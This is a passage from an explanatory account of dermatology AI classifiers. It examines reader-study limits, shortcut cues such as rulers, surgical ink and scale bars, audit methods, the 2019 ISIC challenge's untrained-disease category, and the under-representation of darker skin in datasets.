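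In the same contest, the CNN had an AUC of 0.86 and the dermatologists had an average "ROC area" of 0.79. This comparison is less trustworthy than the one at the doctors' own sensitivity, where the CNN did better. The 0.79 is the average of the doctors' mean sensitivity (86.6%) and specificity (71.3%), which equals the area under two straight lines joining their average point to the corners of the plot. A real curve would bow out above those lines. Under the normal model, a reader with that sensitivity and specificity has an AUC of about 0.88, which is higher than the CNN's.

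In the Stanford figure, the average dermatologist fell below the network's curve in all three tests. The averaging problem explains part of that distance and weakens the finding that the network performed about one standard deviation above the average dermatologist. But most individual dermatologists also fell below the curve, and averaging can't cause that, since Readers A and B both lie exactly on their curve and only their average lies below it. If the Stanford dermatologists had been as skilled as the network, their points would have scattered on both sides of the curve. Most of them were less accurate than the network on those images, though each point was imprecise.

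A classifier may need one threshold to beat a doctor who flags many lesions and another to beat a doctor who flags few, but a clinic can use only one. A classifier set to 83% sensitivity and 83% specificity could miss more cancers than the first doctor and raise more false alarms than the second.

*Human Versus Machine* instead recommends choosing the reader or setting that would do the least harm, given how common the disease is and how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Provost and colleagues published this method in 1998. The table applies it to a clinic with 50 cancers among 1,000 lesions. Each score is one unit for every false alarm plus the stated number of units for every missed cancer, so the lowest score is best.

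| A missed cancer is as bad as | Reader A (95% / 60%) | Classifier (83% / 83%) | Reader B (60% / 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | 390 | 196 | **128** |
| 20 false alarms | 430 | **332** | 448 |
| 100 false alarms | **630** | 1,012 | 2,048 |

All three have the same skill, but each does best in one row. A claim that a classifier is better than a doctor at a decision requires a weight for each kind of mistake, and the contests of 2018 and 2019 reported their results without such weights.

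### What stored images can measure

Researchers can correct the error that averaging introduces, but other limits come from the design of reader studies. These studies use stored photographs, for which a dermatologist has already decided which lesion to photograph and how. Han and colleagues call this preselection and warn that a network may do worse without it. The patient is also absent from these studies, and Tschandl told LISAvienna that "the computer only analyzes an optical snapshot and is really good at it". Fryman (2019), in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions*, quotes a caution from Tschandl and his co-authors that higher accuracy on digital images does not necessarily lead to better care.

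Researchers also enrich the images with cancers so that a small test includes enough of them. Half of the 804 test images in *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists* (2019), another contest from Brinker's group, were melanomas. In PanDerm's reader study, Yan and colleagues showed people ten images at a time, always including two melanomas. In the Seoul hospital's records, melanomas were 83 of 10,426 biopsied lesions, or 0.8%. Enrichment greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct. Brinker's CNN had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 86.5%, so 58% of its alarms would be correct if 20 of every 100 lesions were melanomas, and 4% would be correct at the Seoul rate. Enrichment may also change how doctors answer, because a doctor who notices that half the lesions are melanomas has reason to become more suspicious.

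In several contests, the researchers set the classifier's threshold to match the doctors' scores. Even a preset threshold can perform differently on new images. At its market setting, Moleanalyzer Pro had a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 76.7% on Haenssle's 100 cases. On the 1,511 images from the ISIC contest, the same setting gave 84.7% and 84.1%. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.918 to 0.926, so the network could tell the lesions apart about equally well on both sets. But it missed about 15% of the cancers in the ISIC images, compared with 5% in Haenssle's cases, a difference that the AUC alone doesn't show.

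Doctors in a reader study also know that their answers will not harm anyone, which Medical Xpress lists among the limits of the 2018 contest. The effect could go either way, since they may be careless or may call fewer lesions malignant than a doctor who fears missing a melanoma. Only trials on patients can measure how doctors decide when their answers affect someone's care.

Reader studies still have strengths. The classifier and the doctors judge the same images, so neither side can do better by having easier patients. A biopsy has usually confirmed the diagnosis, at least for the cancers, whereas a clinic may never learn about a cancer that everyone overlooked. Reader studies are also much quicker to run, which makes them the only practical way to compare 139 algorithms at once. The Seoul hospital needed more than eleven years of biopsies to collect 83 melanomas, while a researcher with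 an image archive can assemble that many in an afternoon and show them to hundreds of doctors.

Reader studies can also isolate the effect of one change, which is hard to do in a clinic. Haenssle's team showed the same doctors the same lesions with and without the patient's details to measure how much those details helped. *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*, from Brinker's group, describes a public benchmark with two image sets, one of photographs and one of dermoscopic images, and the scores of the dermatologists who judged them. Anyone with a new classifier can test it on the same images and compare its results with those of 145 or 157 dermatologists, without recruiting any. The benchmark is meant for white-skinned Western populations, so it can't be used to measure how a classifier performs on darker skin.

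## Rulers, ink and scale bars: classifiers that read the wrong cue

Reader studies are also limited because they count correct answers without showing what in the image produced them. A skin classifier can rely on shortcuts, as the pneumonia networks did, and doctors introduced many of the misleading cues in skin archives.

Dermatologists often put a small ruler beside a lesion that worries them to record its size, or mark it with violet ink for a biopsy, but they usually do neither for a mole that doesn't worry them. *CAMEO* (2026), which proposes a training method for fairer classifiers, lists three misleading cues that recur in dermoscopic archives: rulers, the tone of the surrounding skin, and the dark corners that some devices leave in the picture.

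Suppose an archive has 1,000 images of cancers and 1,000 of moles, and a ruler appears in 400 of the cancer images and 100 of the mole images (the numbers are invented). Then 80% of the images with a ruler show a cancer. During training, the penalty for each image is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the lesion beside a ruler could be either a cancer or a mole, a network that ignores the ruler gives cancer a probability of 50%, and its average penalty is 0.69. A network that uses the ruler gives cancer a probability of 80%, and its average penalty is 0.50. Training therefore strengthens filters that respond to rulers, and a row of black ticks is much easier to detect than an irregular pigment pattern.

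The ruler is four times as common among the cancers as among the benign lesions, so its presence multiplies the odds of cancer by four. A lesion whose appearance alone suggests a 20% chance of cancer goes up to 50%. This inference is sound within the archive, but it fails in a clinic where staff put a ruler beside every lesion, because the network still multiplies the odds even though the ruler gives no information about cancer. Even in a clinic that measures only worrying lesions, the score partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion, and that part is no use as a second opinion.

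*ICON decomposition* (2026) tested this mechanism by adding an artificial microscope-lens mark to images from a 2019 ISIC collection at controlled rates and training a standard CNN on them. The higher the rate, the more the network relied on the mark as a sign of melanoma.

### What the Stanford group reported about rulers

The best-known example of a shortcut in medical AI comes from the Stanford group. In a short commentary, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. They attributed this to their dataset, in which images with rulers were more often malignant. Three of them, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, had worked on the 2017 study.

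The commentary makes this observation in passing. It doesn't give the number of images with rulers or the size of the effect, and it doesn't describe an experiment in which the team added or removed a ruler. Popular retellings make the much stronger claim that the network had learned to detect rulers instead of cancer.

The 2017 network is very unlikely to have relied on rulers alone. If a classifier used only the presence of a ruler, its AUC would be the average of the share of cancers with a ruler and the share of benign lesions without one. In the invented archive above, this gives (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65. For such a classifier to reach the 0.96 that the 2017 network scored on photographs, rulers would have to appear in something like 96% of the cancers and only 4% of the benign lesions, and doctors don't use them that consistently.

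A smaller effect is quite possible, though. The 2017 training and test images shared sources, so a ruler would have been as useful a cue in testing as in training. It could have added a few hundredths to the AUC or almost nothing, and nobody can tell which without a count of the rulers.

### Violet ink on the same moles

A German experiment measured an effect that the Stanford group had only noticed. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler, Haenssle and colleagues tested a CNN that was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 moles and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the skin with a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked images by hand to leave only the lesion.

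| | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Violet ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink caused the network to flag 41 more harmless moles, even though the lesions themselves were identical. Winkler's team suggested that many of the melanomas in the training images may have had ink beside them, which would make this the same kind of shortcut as the rulers.

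The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and mostly preserved their ranking. A clinic that inked every lesion could therefore recover much of the lost specificity by raising the threshold. But real clinics ink only some lesions, so an inked mole can score higher than an unmarked melanoma. The AUC of 0.922 doesn't reflect this, because it compares inked lesions only with other inked lesions.

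Cropping the images reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 from the photographs without any ink. Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin was raising the scores, or perhaps the network works better when the lesion fills the frame. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

It also provides little evidence about the more dangerous error. A network that associates ink with melanoma might classify unmarked lesions as benign and miss cancers that nobody has marked yet. This network missed one of the 23 unmarked melanomas, and with so few cancers its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

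### Scale bars

Many dermatoscopes and camera programs add a scale bar to the picture, and each manufacturer's bar looks different. In a follow-up study, Winkler, Sies and colleagues drew the bars of different manufacturers onto images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, making six altered sets, and kept one set without bars. This experiment was better controlled than the one with ink, because drawing a bar on a stored image changes nothing else, while a second photograph may differ slightly in angle or light. The classifier was Moleanalyzer Pro, the commercial CNN from Haenssle's second comparison with doctors, which by then had been trained on more than 150,000 images.

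Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%, so it flagged 13 of the 107 moles. Two of the six scale bars did not significantly change its specificity. The other four reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so the network flagged at least 60 of the moles, and all 107 with the worst bar.

Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% for every bar. With the worst bar, the network flagged every mole and still missed at least one melanoma, so it would have done better to flag everything. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly. The ink had mostly shifted the scores upwards, but one of these bars lowered the AUC to 0.520, which left the network little better than guessing at telling moles from melanomas.

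The difference between bars probably comes from the training archive. If most images with one manufacturer's bar came from a clinic that mainly photographed melanomas, that bar would become a strong cue, while a bar from a clinic with an ordinary mix of lesions would not. Winkler and colleagues don't report how often each bar appeared in the training images, so this is a guess. Whatever the reason, a hospital that used this classifier with the wrong brand of camera could get false alarms on benign moles.

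### What the 2017 saliency maps could not rule out

Researchers usually look for shortcuts with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the classifier's output. These maps work well when the cue is a small object in one place. In the ink study they highlighted the blue markings, and in earlier work on chest X-rays they highlighted the metal tokens that identified the hospital.

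The nine maps that Esteva and colleagues published mostly marked the lesion, but they can't rule out a shortcut. Nine is a small sample, and a map of a photograph without a ruler can't show how the network would react to one. A map also shows where the network is sensitive but not to what. If a map highlights the lesion, the network may be responding to the pigment pattern or to the colour of the lighting.

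Finally, a saliency map can miss a cue that is spread over the whole picture, because it treats pixels one at a time. A 299 by 299 colour image contains 268,203 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose that raising any one of them by a small amount raises the probability of melanoma by only 0.00001 times that amount. The map would look blank next to a few strongly marked pixels on the lesion. But if different lighting raises all the numbers by 0.05, the probability goes up by about 268,203 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.13, enough to change many diagnoses.

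A map can also look right by accident, because photographers put the lesion in the middle. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* checked for this with a newer CNN. It compared the brightest fifth of three kinds of saliency map with the true outline of the lesion in four test images. The average overlap was between 0.19 and 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match, and no map did as well as a fixed disc in the centre of every picture. In two of the images, another technique showed that the centre of the lesion counted against the network's diagnosis and the surrounding skin counted in its favour. Four images prove little about the network, but the disc is a sensible comparison that the 2017 study didn't make.

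### An audit with generated images

A more direct test is to change something in the image and watch the score, as Winkler's team did with ink. This works when the researcher already suspects a cue. To find unsuspected ones, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images. These are altered copies of a real photograph that look realistic but get a different answer from the classifier. The audit had four steps:

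1. For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to make two copies of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The training discouraged any change that didn't affect the score.
2. The team discarded pairs that failed to get the intended scores or had visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists, without knowing which copy was which, independently chose the one that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed.
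4. The team counted how often each difference appeared over thousands of images, and whether it went with the benign or the malignant copy.

They audited five classifiers on dermoscopic images and on photographs. Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. Two were academic: an early version of ModelDerm, which was later approved in Europe, and an imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. The fifth was DeepDerm, the reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford network.

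Much of the result is reassuring. For every classifier, the copies differed most often in how dark the lesion was, and the classifiers usually treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. DeepDerm and both apps also responded to irregular pigment networks in dermoscopic images, and the competition model responded to a blue-white veil. The exception was ModelDerm, trained only on ordinary photographs, which treated darker lesions in dermoscopic images as more likely to be benign.

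The classifiers also used features that dermatologists don't. The benign copy usually had more hair in dermoscopic images, but in photographs the malignant copy sometimes did. Scanoma and ModelDerm rated skin with deeper grooves as more benign. Roxana Daneshjou, the audit's senior author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might learn to associate hair with melanoma if its training archive happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

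One cue was how pink the skin looked. The dermatologists often noted a pink tint over the whole picture, which suggested lighting or camera settings rather than inflamed skin. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by as much as 0.17 but raised Scanoma's, so the same change in lighting could push one classifier towards "benign" and the other towards "malignant".

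This finding is the best available evidence about the 2017 network, whose saliency maps would have missed this kind of cue. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, said in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps work poorly in dermatology because the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone. DeepDerm is only a reconstruction, so the size of the effect may be different in the original network.

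Counterfactual audits have weaknesses too. Dermatologists can list only differences they notice and have words for. A feature that is rare in the images, such as an adhesive patch, may strongly affect the classifier yet never appear in the counts. The generator also needs many melanoma images. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) had 584 among 33,126 images, so it repeated each one five times during training. It also used images of 128 by 128 pixels, a size at which fine hairs and ruler ticks are likely to blur away.

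Other audit tools err in the opposite direction. Some search a network's internal numbers for a pattern associated with a concept such as "ruler". *ICON decomposition* found that two common tools of this type flagged artifacts that the network had never learned to use. A network may register a ruler, like most things in a picture, without it affecting the diagnosis.

### Newer models and purple dots

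At least some large multimodal models, which take both text and images, have the same problem, even though they don't learn mainly from dermatology archives. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They asked OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models, whether a lesion was benign or malignant.

Their method starts with a list of about 20,000 common English words plus dermatological terms. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each photograph. The researchers then find the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal numbers that corresponds to each word, and calculate whether a small step in that direction makes the answer "malignant" more likely. This measures an effect on the answer rather than a correlation with it. In tests on artificial images with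 a misleading feature, the method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation.

Two of the concepts that pushed the model's answer towards "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The photographs that best matched them instead showed blue and purple ink of the kind dermatologists use to mark biopsy sites. To confirm the ink's effect, the researchers drew purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin, and the model's probability of malignancy went up.

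The effect depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a few example images with their diagnoses, the dots no longer affected the score on the palest skin (types I and II on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale) but still raised it on the darkest (types V and VI). The examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin tones. Because the effect can change with the prompt, a hospital that checks a model for this shortcut would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the prompt.

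A slightly larger version of OpenFlamingo also gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face, neck or scalp. That could lead to missed cancers, since all three get a lot of sun. Saliency maps and generated counterfactuals don't handle a cue like this well, because the background covers most of the picture.

These are small research models, far weaker than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two models Lynch tested on skin lesions. The ranking method can't be applied to either because it needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide, but anyone who can upload a picture could run the purple-dot test on them.

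### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to photograph the lesion without ink or scale bars. Winkler's team advised against ink in any image meant for a CNN, and later against scale bars unless the software has a specific countermeasure. Ink can be avoided by photographing the lesion before marking it. Scale bars are harder to avoid because a device may add them automatically, and stored images that already have them are harder still to fix. A warning in the manual works only if every user reads it. Software that detects a ruler or scale bar and prompts the user to take another picture would be more dependable, and so would automatic cropping, given how well cropping by hand worked.

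Cropping can't remove ink or hair that lies across the lesion. Some researchers go further and blank out everything outside the lesion's outline, with mixed results across archives. This removes rulers, but it also removes sun damage in the nearby skin, which is a real sign of risk. The classifier then also depends on a second program to draw the outline correctly.

Another option is to clean the training images. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), annotators went through the 2019 ISIC images one by one and painted over every ink mark in bright green to record its position and shape. Developers can use these green masks to remove the ink, leave those images out, or measure how often ink appears alongside melanoma. The work is slow, and it covers only the artifacts the annotators were looking for.

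Augmentation can weaken or remove the correlation in the training data. In the invented archive, 40% of cancers and 10% of moles had a ruler. Pasting rulers onto a third of the moles that lack one would bring the moles to 40% as well, so a ruler would no longer help predict the diagnosis. Pasting them onto random images would only weaken the link. If half of all images without a ruler received one, the rates would be 70% and 55%, and a ruler would still be a slight sign of cancer. *CAMEO* applies a similar idea to skin tone, altering the skin around the lesion in training images and leaving the lesion unchanged.

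Augmentation is the most convincing of these remedies for a known cue, because it removes the benefit of learning the shortcut and doesn't rely on the user. Clean photographs are still worth having, since they take little effort and also protect classifiers already on sale. But a developer can only paste in, paint over or warn about a cue that someone has already noticed. Before the audit, few people would have thought to test for a pink tint. Developers can find the effect of unnoticed cues, if not the cues themselves, by testing the classifier on images from clinics that supplied none of its training data.

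## The 2019 ISIC challenge: new clinics and diseases missing from training

ISIC, the collaboration behind the public image archive, attempted such a test in 2019. Hospitals in many countries contribute to the archive. It held 12,086 images in March 2016, according to *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*, and ISIC now counts more than 500,000.

Since 2016 ISIC has also run contests in which teams train programs on labelled images, then submit predictions for test images whose diagnoses ISIC keeps secret. In the early contests, teams mostly had to predict whether a lesion was a melanoma. ISIC made the 2019 contest harder by including test images of diseases that were absent from the training images.

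### The contest

The teams received 25,331 dermoscopic images for training, mainly from the Medical University of Vienna and the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. The images covered eight diagnoses: melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis (which includes seborrheic keratosis), dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. The 8,238 test images came from the same two hospitals and from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. No lesion appeared in both the training and test sets.

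ISIC (2019) told teams to expect a ninth category, "None of the others", but gave them no examples of it. It contained images of scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections, harmless growths and normal variations in skin colour. Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, count 2,047 such images, a quarter of the test set.

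Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions based on the images alone. ISIC ranked the entries by balanced accuracy over the nine categories. The winner scored 63.6%, and the lowest entry on the leaderboard scored 4.8%, less than half the score expected from random guessing.

### Vienna and Barcelona

In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) compared results on two parts of the test set. One was the older Vienna benchmark from the 2018 contest, in which images are cropped with the lesion in the centre. The other was a new Barcelona collection that they had built to resemble clinical practice, with many uncropped images and lesions in awkward places. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the Vienna benchmark and 58.8% on the Barcelona images.

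Untrained diseases explain only part of that gap. The median entry scored 68% on the Vienna benchmark, 49% on Barcelona images of the eight trained diseases, and 42% once the untrained diseases were added. So about 19 points of the 26-point drop came from the Barcelona images being harder, even for trained diseases.

Moving to a new clinic does not explain the drop, because Barcelona had supplied nearly half of the training images. The four countries that supplied no training images appear to be the source that Combalia and colleagues label "external", which is part of the Vienna benchmark. The table gives the average results of the top 25 algorithms.

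| Source of the test images | Nevi named correctly | Melanomas named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 74% | 70% |
| "External" | 92% | 75% |
| MoleMax camera, Vienna | 99% | 0% |

The algorithms did better on tidy images from unfamiliar clinics than on untidy ones from a familiar clinic. The 23-point drop is therefore mainly evidence about the effects of image quality and case mix. These effects matter just as much to a hospital, because its photographs will probably look more like Barcelona's.

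The last row of the table seems to reflect a shortcut. MoleMax is a camera system for tracking moles over time, so most of its pictures presumably show moles, and a network that recognizes the look of MoleMax pictures can label them as nevi without using any features of the lesion. Combalia and colleagues attribute the result to the uneven mix of melanomas and nevi among the sources. A rate of exactly zero across 25 algorithms also suggests that the test set contained very few MoleMax melanomas, perhaps only one.

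The algorithms had trouble with atypical lesions from every source. The top 25 recognized 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment, and they misclassified 27% of the unpigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma. They correctly classified only 35% of crusted moles. Pen marks had led Winkler's classifier to label moles malignant, but here the algorithms correctly diagnosed fewer melanomas with pen marks (53%) than without (71%).

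Information about the patient helped little. The winning team scored 63.4% when it used age, sex and the lesion's location along with the images, and 63.6% with images alone. Entries that used the extra information averaged 56%, compared with 50% for those that used only images, but only 16 teams submitted such entries, so the two averages come from different groups of teams.

A 2026 study gives a better idea of how much a truly new source of images can hurt performance. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* trained a four-class model on the Vienna collection and one other, then tested it on smartphone photographs from a third. The model's average F1 score across classes fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. The photographs also came from a different kind of camera, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the clinic from that of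 the device.

### Eighteen dermatologists on the same images

Combalia and colleagues also recruited 18 board-certified dermatologists, each with at least two years of daily dermoscopy. After practising on training images, they classified test images in batches of 30 and could choose the untrained category. They gave 2,460 answers on 1,269 images. The table shows the share of images that each group classified correctly.

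| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Nevus | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Untrained disease | 26% | 6% | 1% |

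The best algorithm diagnosed 19.0 of 30 lesions correctly, compared with 15.7 for the average dermatologist. The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists in five of the eight trained categories, including melanoma, and were within five points in the other three. Their lead on melanoma is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (64% to 77% for the algorithms, 53% to 71% for the dermatologists). Combalia and colleagues' summary, that algorithms did better than experts in most categories, holds for the best entries, but the average algorithm was clearly ahead only on basal cell carcinoma and nevi.

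On diseases missing from training, the order reversed and the dermatologists did better than the algorithms, though both did poorly. A doctor can recognize psoriasis more easily by looking at the patient's elbows and scalp than by looking at a single magnified patch of skin.

When the top 25 algorithms classified images from categories missing from training, they called 47.1% of them malignant across the full test set, or about 960 false cancer diagnoses. They labelled 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. They called another 15% actinic keratosis, which doctors often treat. Colour probably explains much of this, since basal cell carcinomas are often pink and so are most of the lesions in these images. The algorithms classified scars as basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time and normal variants, such as patches of darker skin, as melanoma 31% of the time.

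### Why the network can't answer "none of these"

A network trained on eight diseases produces eight scores, one per disease. The formula that turns scores into probabilities, called softmax, is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score for disease k and the sum runs over all the trained diseases. The probabilities always add up to 1, so an image of something else still has its full 100% shared out among the diseases on the list.

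The invented example below uses only four diseases to keep it short. It has two images, one of an obvious basal cell carcinoma and one of a patch of eczema.

| | Nevus | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, carcinoma | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Scores, eczema | −4 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Probabilities, either image | 1.8% | 0.6% | 95.8% | 1.8% |

Every score for the eczema is six points lower, which could have been a useful sign that the image resembles nothing on the list. But lowering all the scores by the same amount divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so only the differences between scores affect the result. The eczema can therefore get 95.8% for basal cell carcinoma without looking much like one, because it looks more like one than like the other three.

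Training doesn't encourage the network to give low scores to unfamiliar images, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities.

The 2017 Stanford network was less exposed to this problem because its much longer list of 757 classes covered inflammatory conditions as well as growths. It still had to assign every image to one of those classes.

### Attempts at rejection

One remedy is to answer "unknown" when the highest probability is below a cut-off such as 0.6. This catches images whose probabilities are spread over several diseases, but not the eczema above. *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (2019), by one of the entrants, instead used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Entropy would not catch the eczema either, because the eczema's value is 0.22, close to the minimum of zero. Four equal probabilities would give 1.39.

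The winning team, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, added a ninth class that they hoped would catch anything unfamiliar. As they describe in *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (2020), they trained their networks on this class with 353 pictures from the web, showing healthy skin as well as warts, cysts and other harmless changes. Combalia and colleagues report that the top algorithm recognized only 1.6% of the images of conditions missing from training.

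The ninth class still had an AUC of 0.775, so an image of a disease missing from training usually got a higher "unknown" probability than an image of a trained disease. But that probability was rarely the highest of the nine. A lower threshold for the ninth class would have caught more images of missing diseases, and would also have rejected some lesions that the networks had named correctly.

When the team added patient information, the AUC for the ninth class fell to 0.612. The web pictures came without age, sex or body site, and the networks seem to have learned to label images without this information "unknown". The team had foreseen this and randomly deleted some of the information from the other training images, but this didn't prevent the problem.

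Gessert and colleagues had measured a balanced accuracy of 72.5% on their own held-out images, which contained only the eight diseases in the training data. Scoring 72.5% on those eight categories and zero on the ninth would give an average of 64.4%, close to the official 63.6%. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore came from the ninth category, and the team's own test had predicted its results on the other eight quite well.

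The contest score, balanced accuracy, counted the untrained diseases as one category in nine, although they made up a quarter of the images. This gave teams little reason to get better at recognizing them. A cut-off that correctly rejected 30% of the untrained images but lowered accuracy by five points in each of the eight trained categories would change the score by (30 − 8 × 5) / 9, a loss of about 1.1 points. Yet the program would be right on about 610 more untrained images and wrong on only about 310 more of the others. The scoring rule may be why the top three algorithms recognized even fewer of the untrained diseases than the average entry did. Entries whose names mention outlier detection finished anywhere from third place to 46th.

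### Since 2019

The next contests dropped the unknown category. According to ISIC, the 2020 contest supplied 33,126 images from more than 2,000 patients, and participants only had to classify each lesion as benign or malignant. It tested whether seeing a patient's other lesions helps. The 2024 contest switched to small crops from whole-body photographs. ISIC supplied 400,000 of them for training, and the contest drew 3,400 participants.

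ISIC's current test, the *MILK10k Benchmark*, addresses the problem again in a different way. It comes from the dataset that Lynch used and has eleven categories, including "inflammatory and infectious", "other benign" and "other malignant". A program gives each category its own probability, and 0.5 or more counts as a yes. The eleven probabilities need not add up to 1, so a program can answer no to every category.

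The test lesions also include some specific diagnoses absent from the training set, mostly within the two "other" categories. "Other malignant" covers rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. The diseases missing from training in 2019 were mostly benign, so that contest measured false alarms but provided little evidence about the more dangerous error of calling a rare cancer harmless. The benchmark has 479 test lesions, so it will contain few examples of any rare cancer.

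Newer networks have not clearly improved on the 2019 result. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, combined three modern architectures and reached an average F1 score of 0.91 on images held out from the public training set. They split that set by image, so photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and held-out images. On the official test images, excluding diseases missing from training, their balanced accuracy was 65%. The 2019 winner's score on the same eight categories works out to about 71%.

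Ma and colleagues kept the images of diseases missing from training and applied a cut-off of 0.6, but they don't report how many of those images it identified. Their balanced accuracy of 75.4% isn't comparable with 63.6%, because they averaged sensitivity and specificity within each category, while the contest used sensitivity alone. By their definition, a program that never detects a disease still gets 50% for it. One of their comparison networks scored 57% this way but classified under 6% of the images correctly.

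Research on out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike the training data, has made some progress on skin images, but much of it tests easier problems than the one in the contest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) imitated unknown diseases by withholding the two rarest of the eight categories from training, which is a fair substitute. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) instead tested whether a skin classifier could reject chest X-rays, head scans and everyday photographs. This is an easier problem, since a detector that can tell a mole from a chest X-ray may still accept psoriasis. The paper's skin test set had 6,191 images, exactly the number left in the 2019 test set after removing the untrained diseases.

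*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that adding its method to a basic model raised the AUC for detecting outliers from 0.79 to 0.86 on one set of ISIC images and from 0.70 to 0.73 on a second skin collection. A clinic would care more about the error rate at a usable threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the improved detector still accepted 56% of the outliers in the ISIC set and 74% in the other. At the ISIC rate, it would have accepted about 1,150 of the 2,047 images in the 2019 contest that showed diseases missing from training, and rejected about 310 images of diseases included in training.

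## The Diverse Dermatology Images test: darker skin and uncommon diseases

The 2019 contest tested classifiers on unfamiliar diseases, but it could not show whether they worked on darker skin, because the ISIC archive did not record patients' skin tone. Most studies of skin classifiers also left out skin tone. In *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets*, Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021) audited 70 studies that had developed or tested deep learning programs on images of skin disease. Only seven gave any information about skin tone. Those seven used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest), and four of them had no images of types V or VI.

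The other three had very few images of darker skin, or didn't say how many. One grouped types IV to VI together. In another, 3.2% of the training images showed type V skin and 0.3% showed type VI, and the test set had a single type VI image. By one estimate, 3.6% of Americans have type V skin and 9% have type VI.

The imbalance has lasted. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets containing more than 1.1 million images. Skin types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. The 5.8% is an estimate, because fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type and the team trained a program to infer the rest. The number of diseases covered by the images is still growing for types I and II but has stayed close to zero for types V and VI.

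### 656 biopsied lesions

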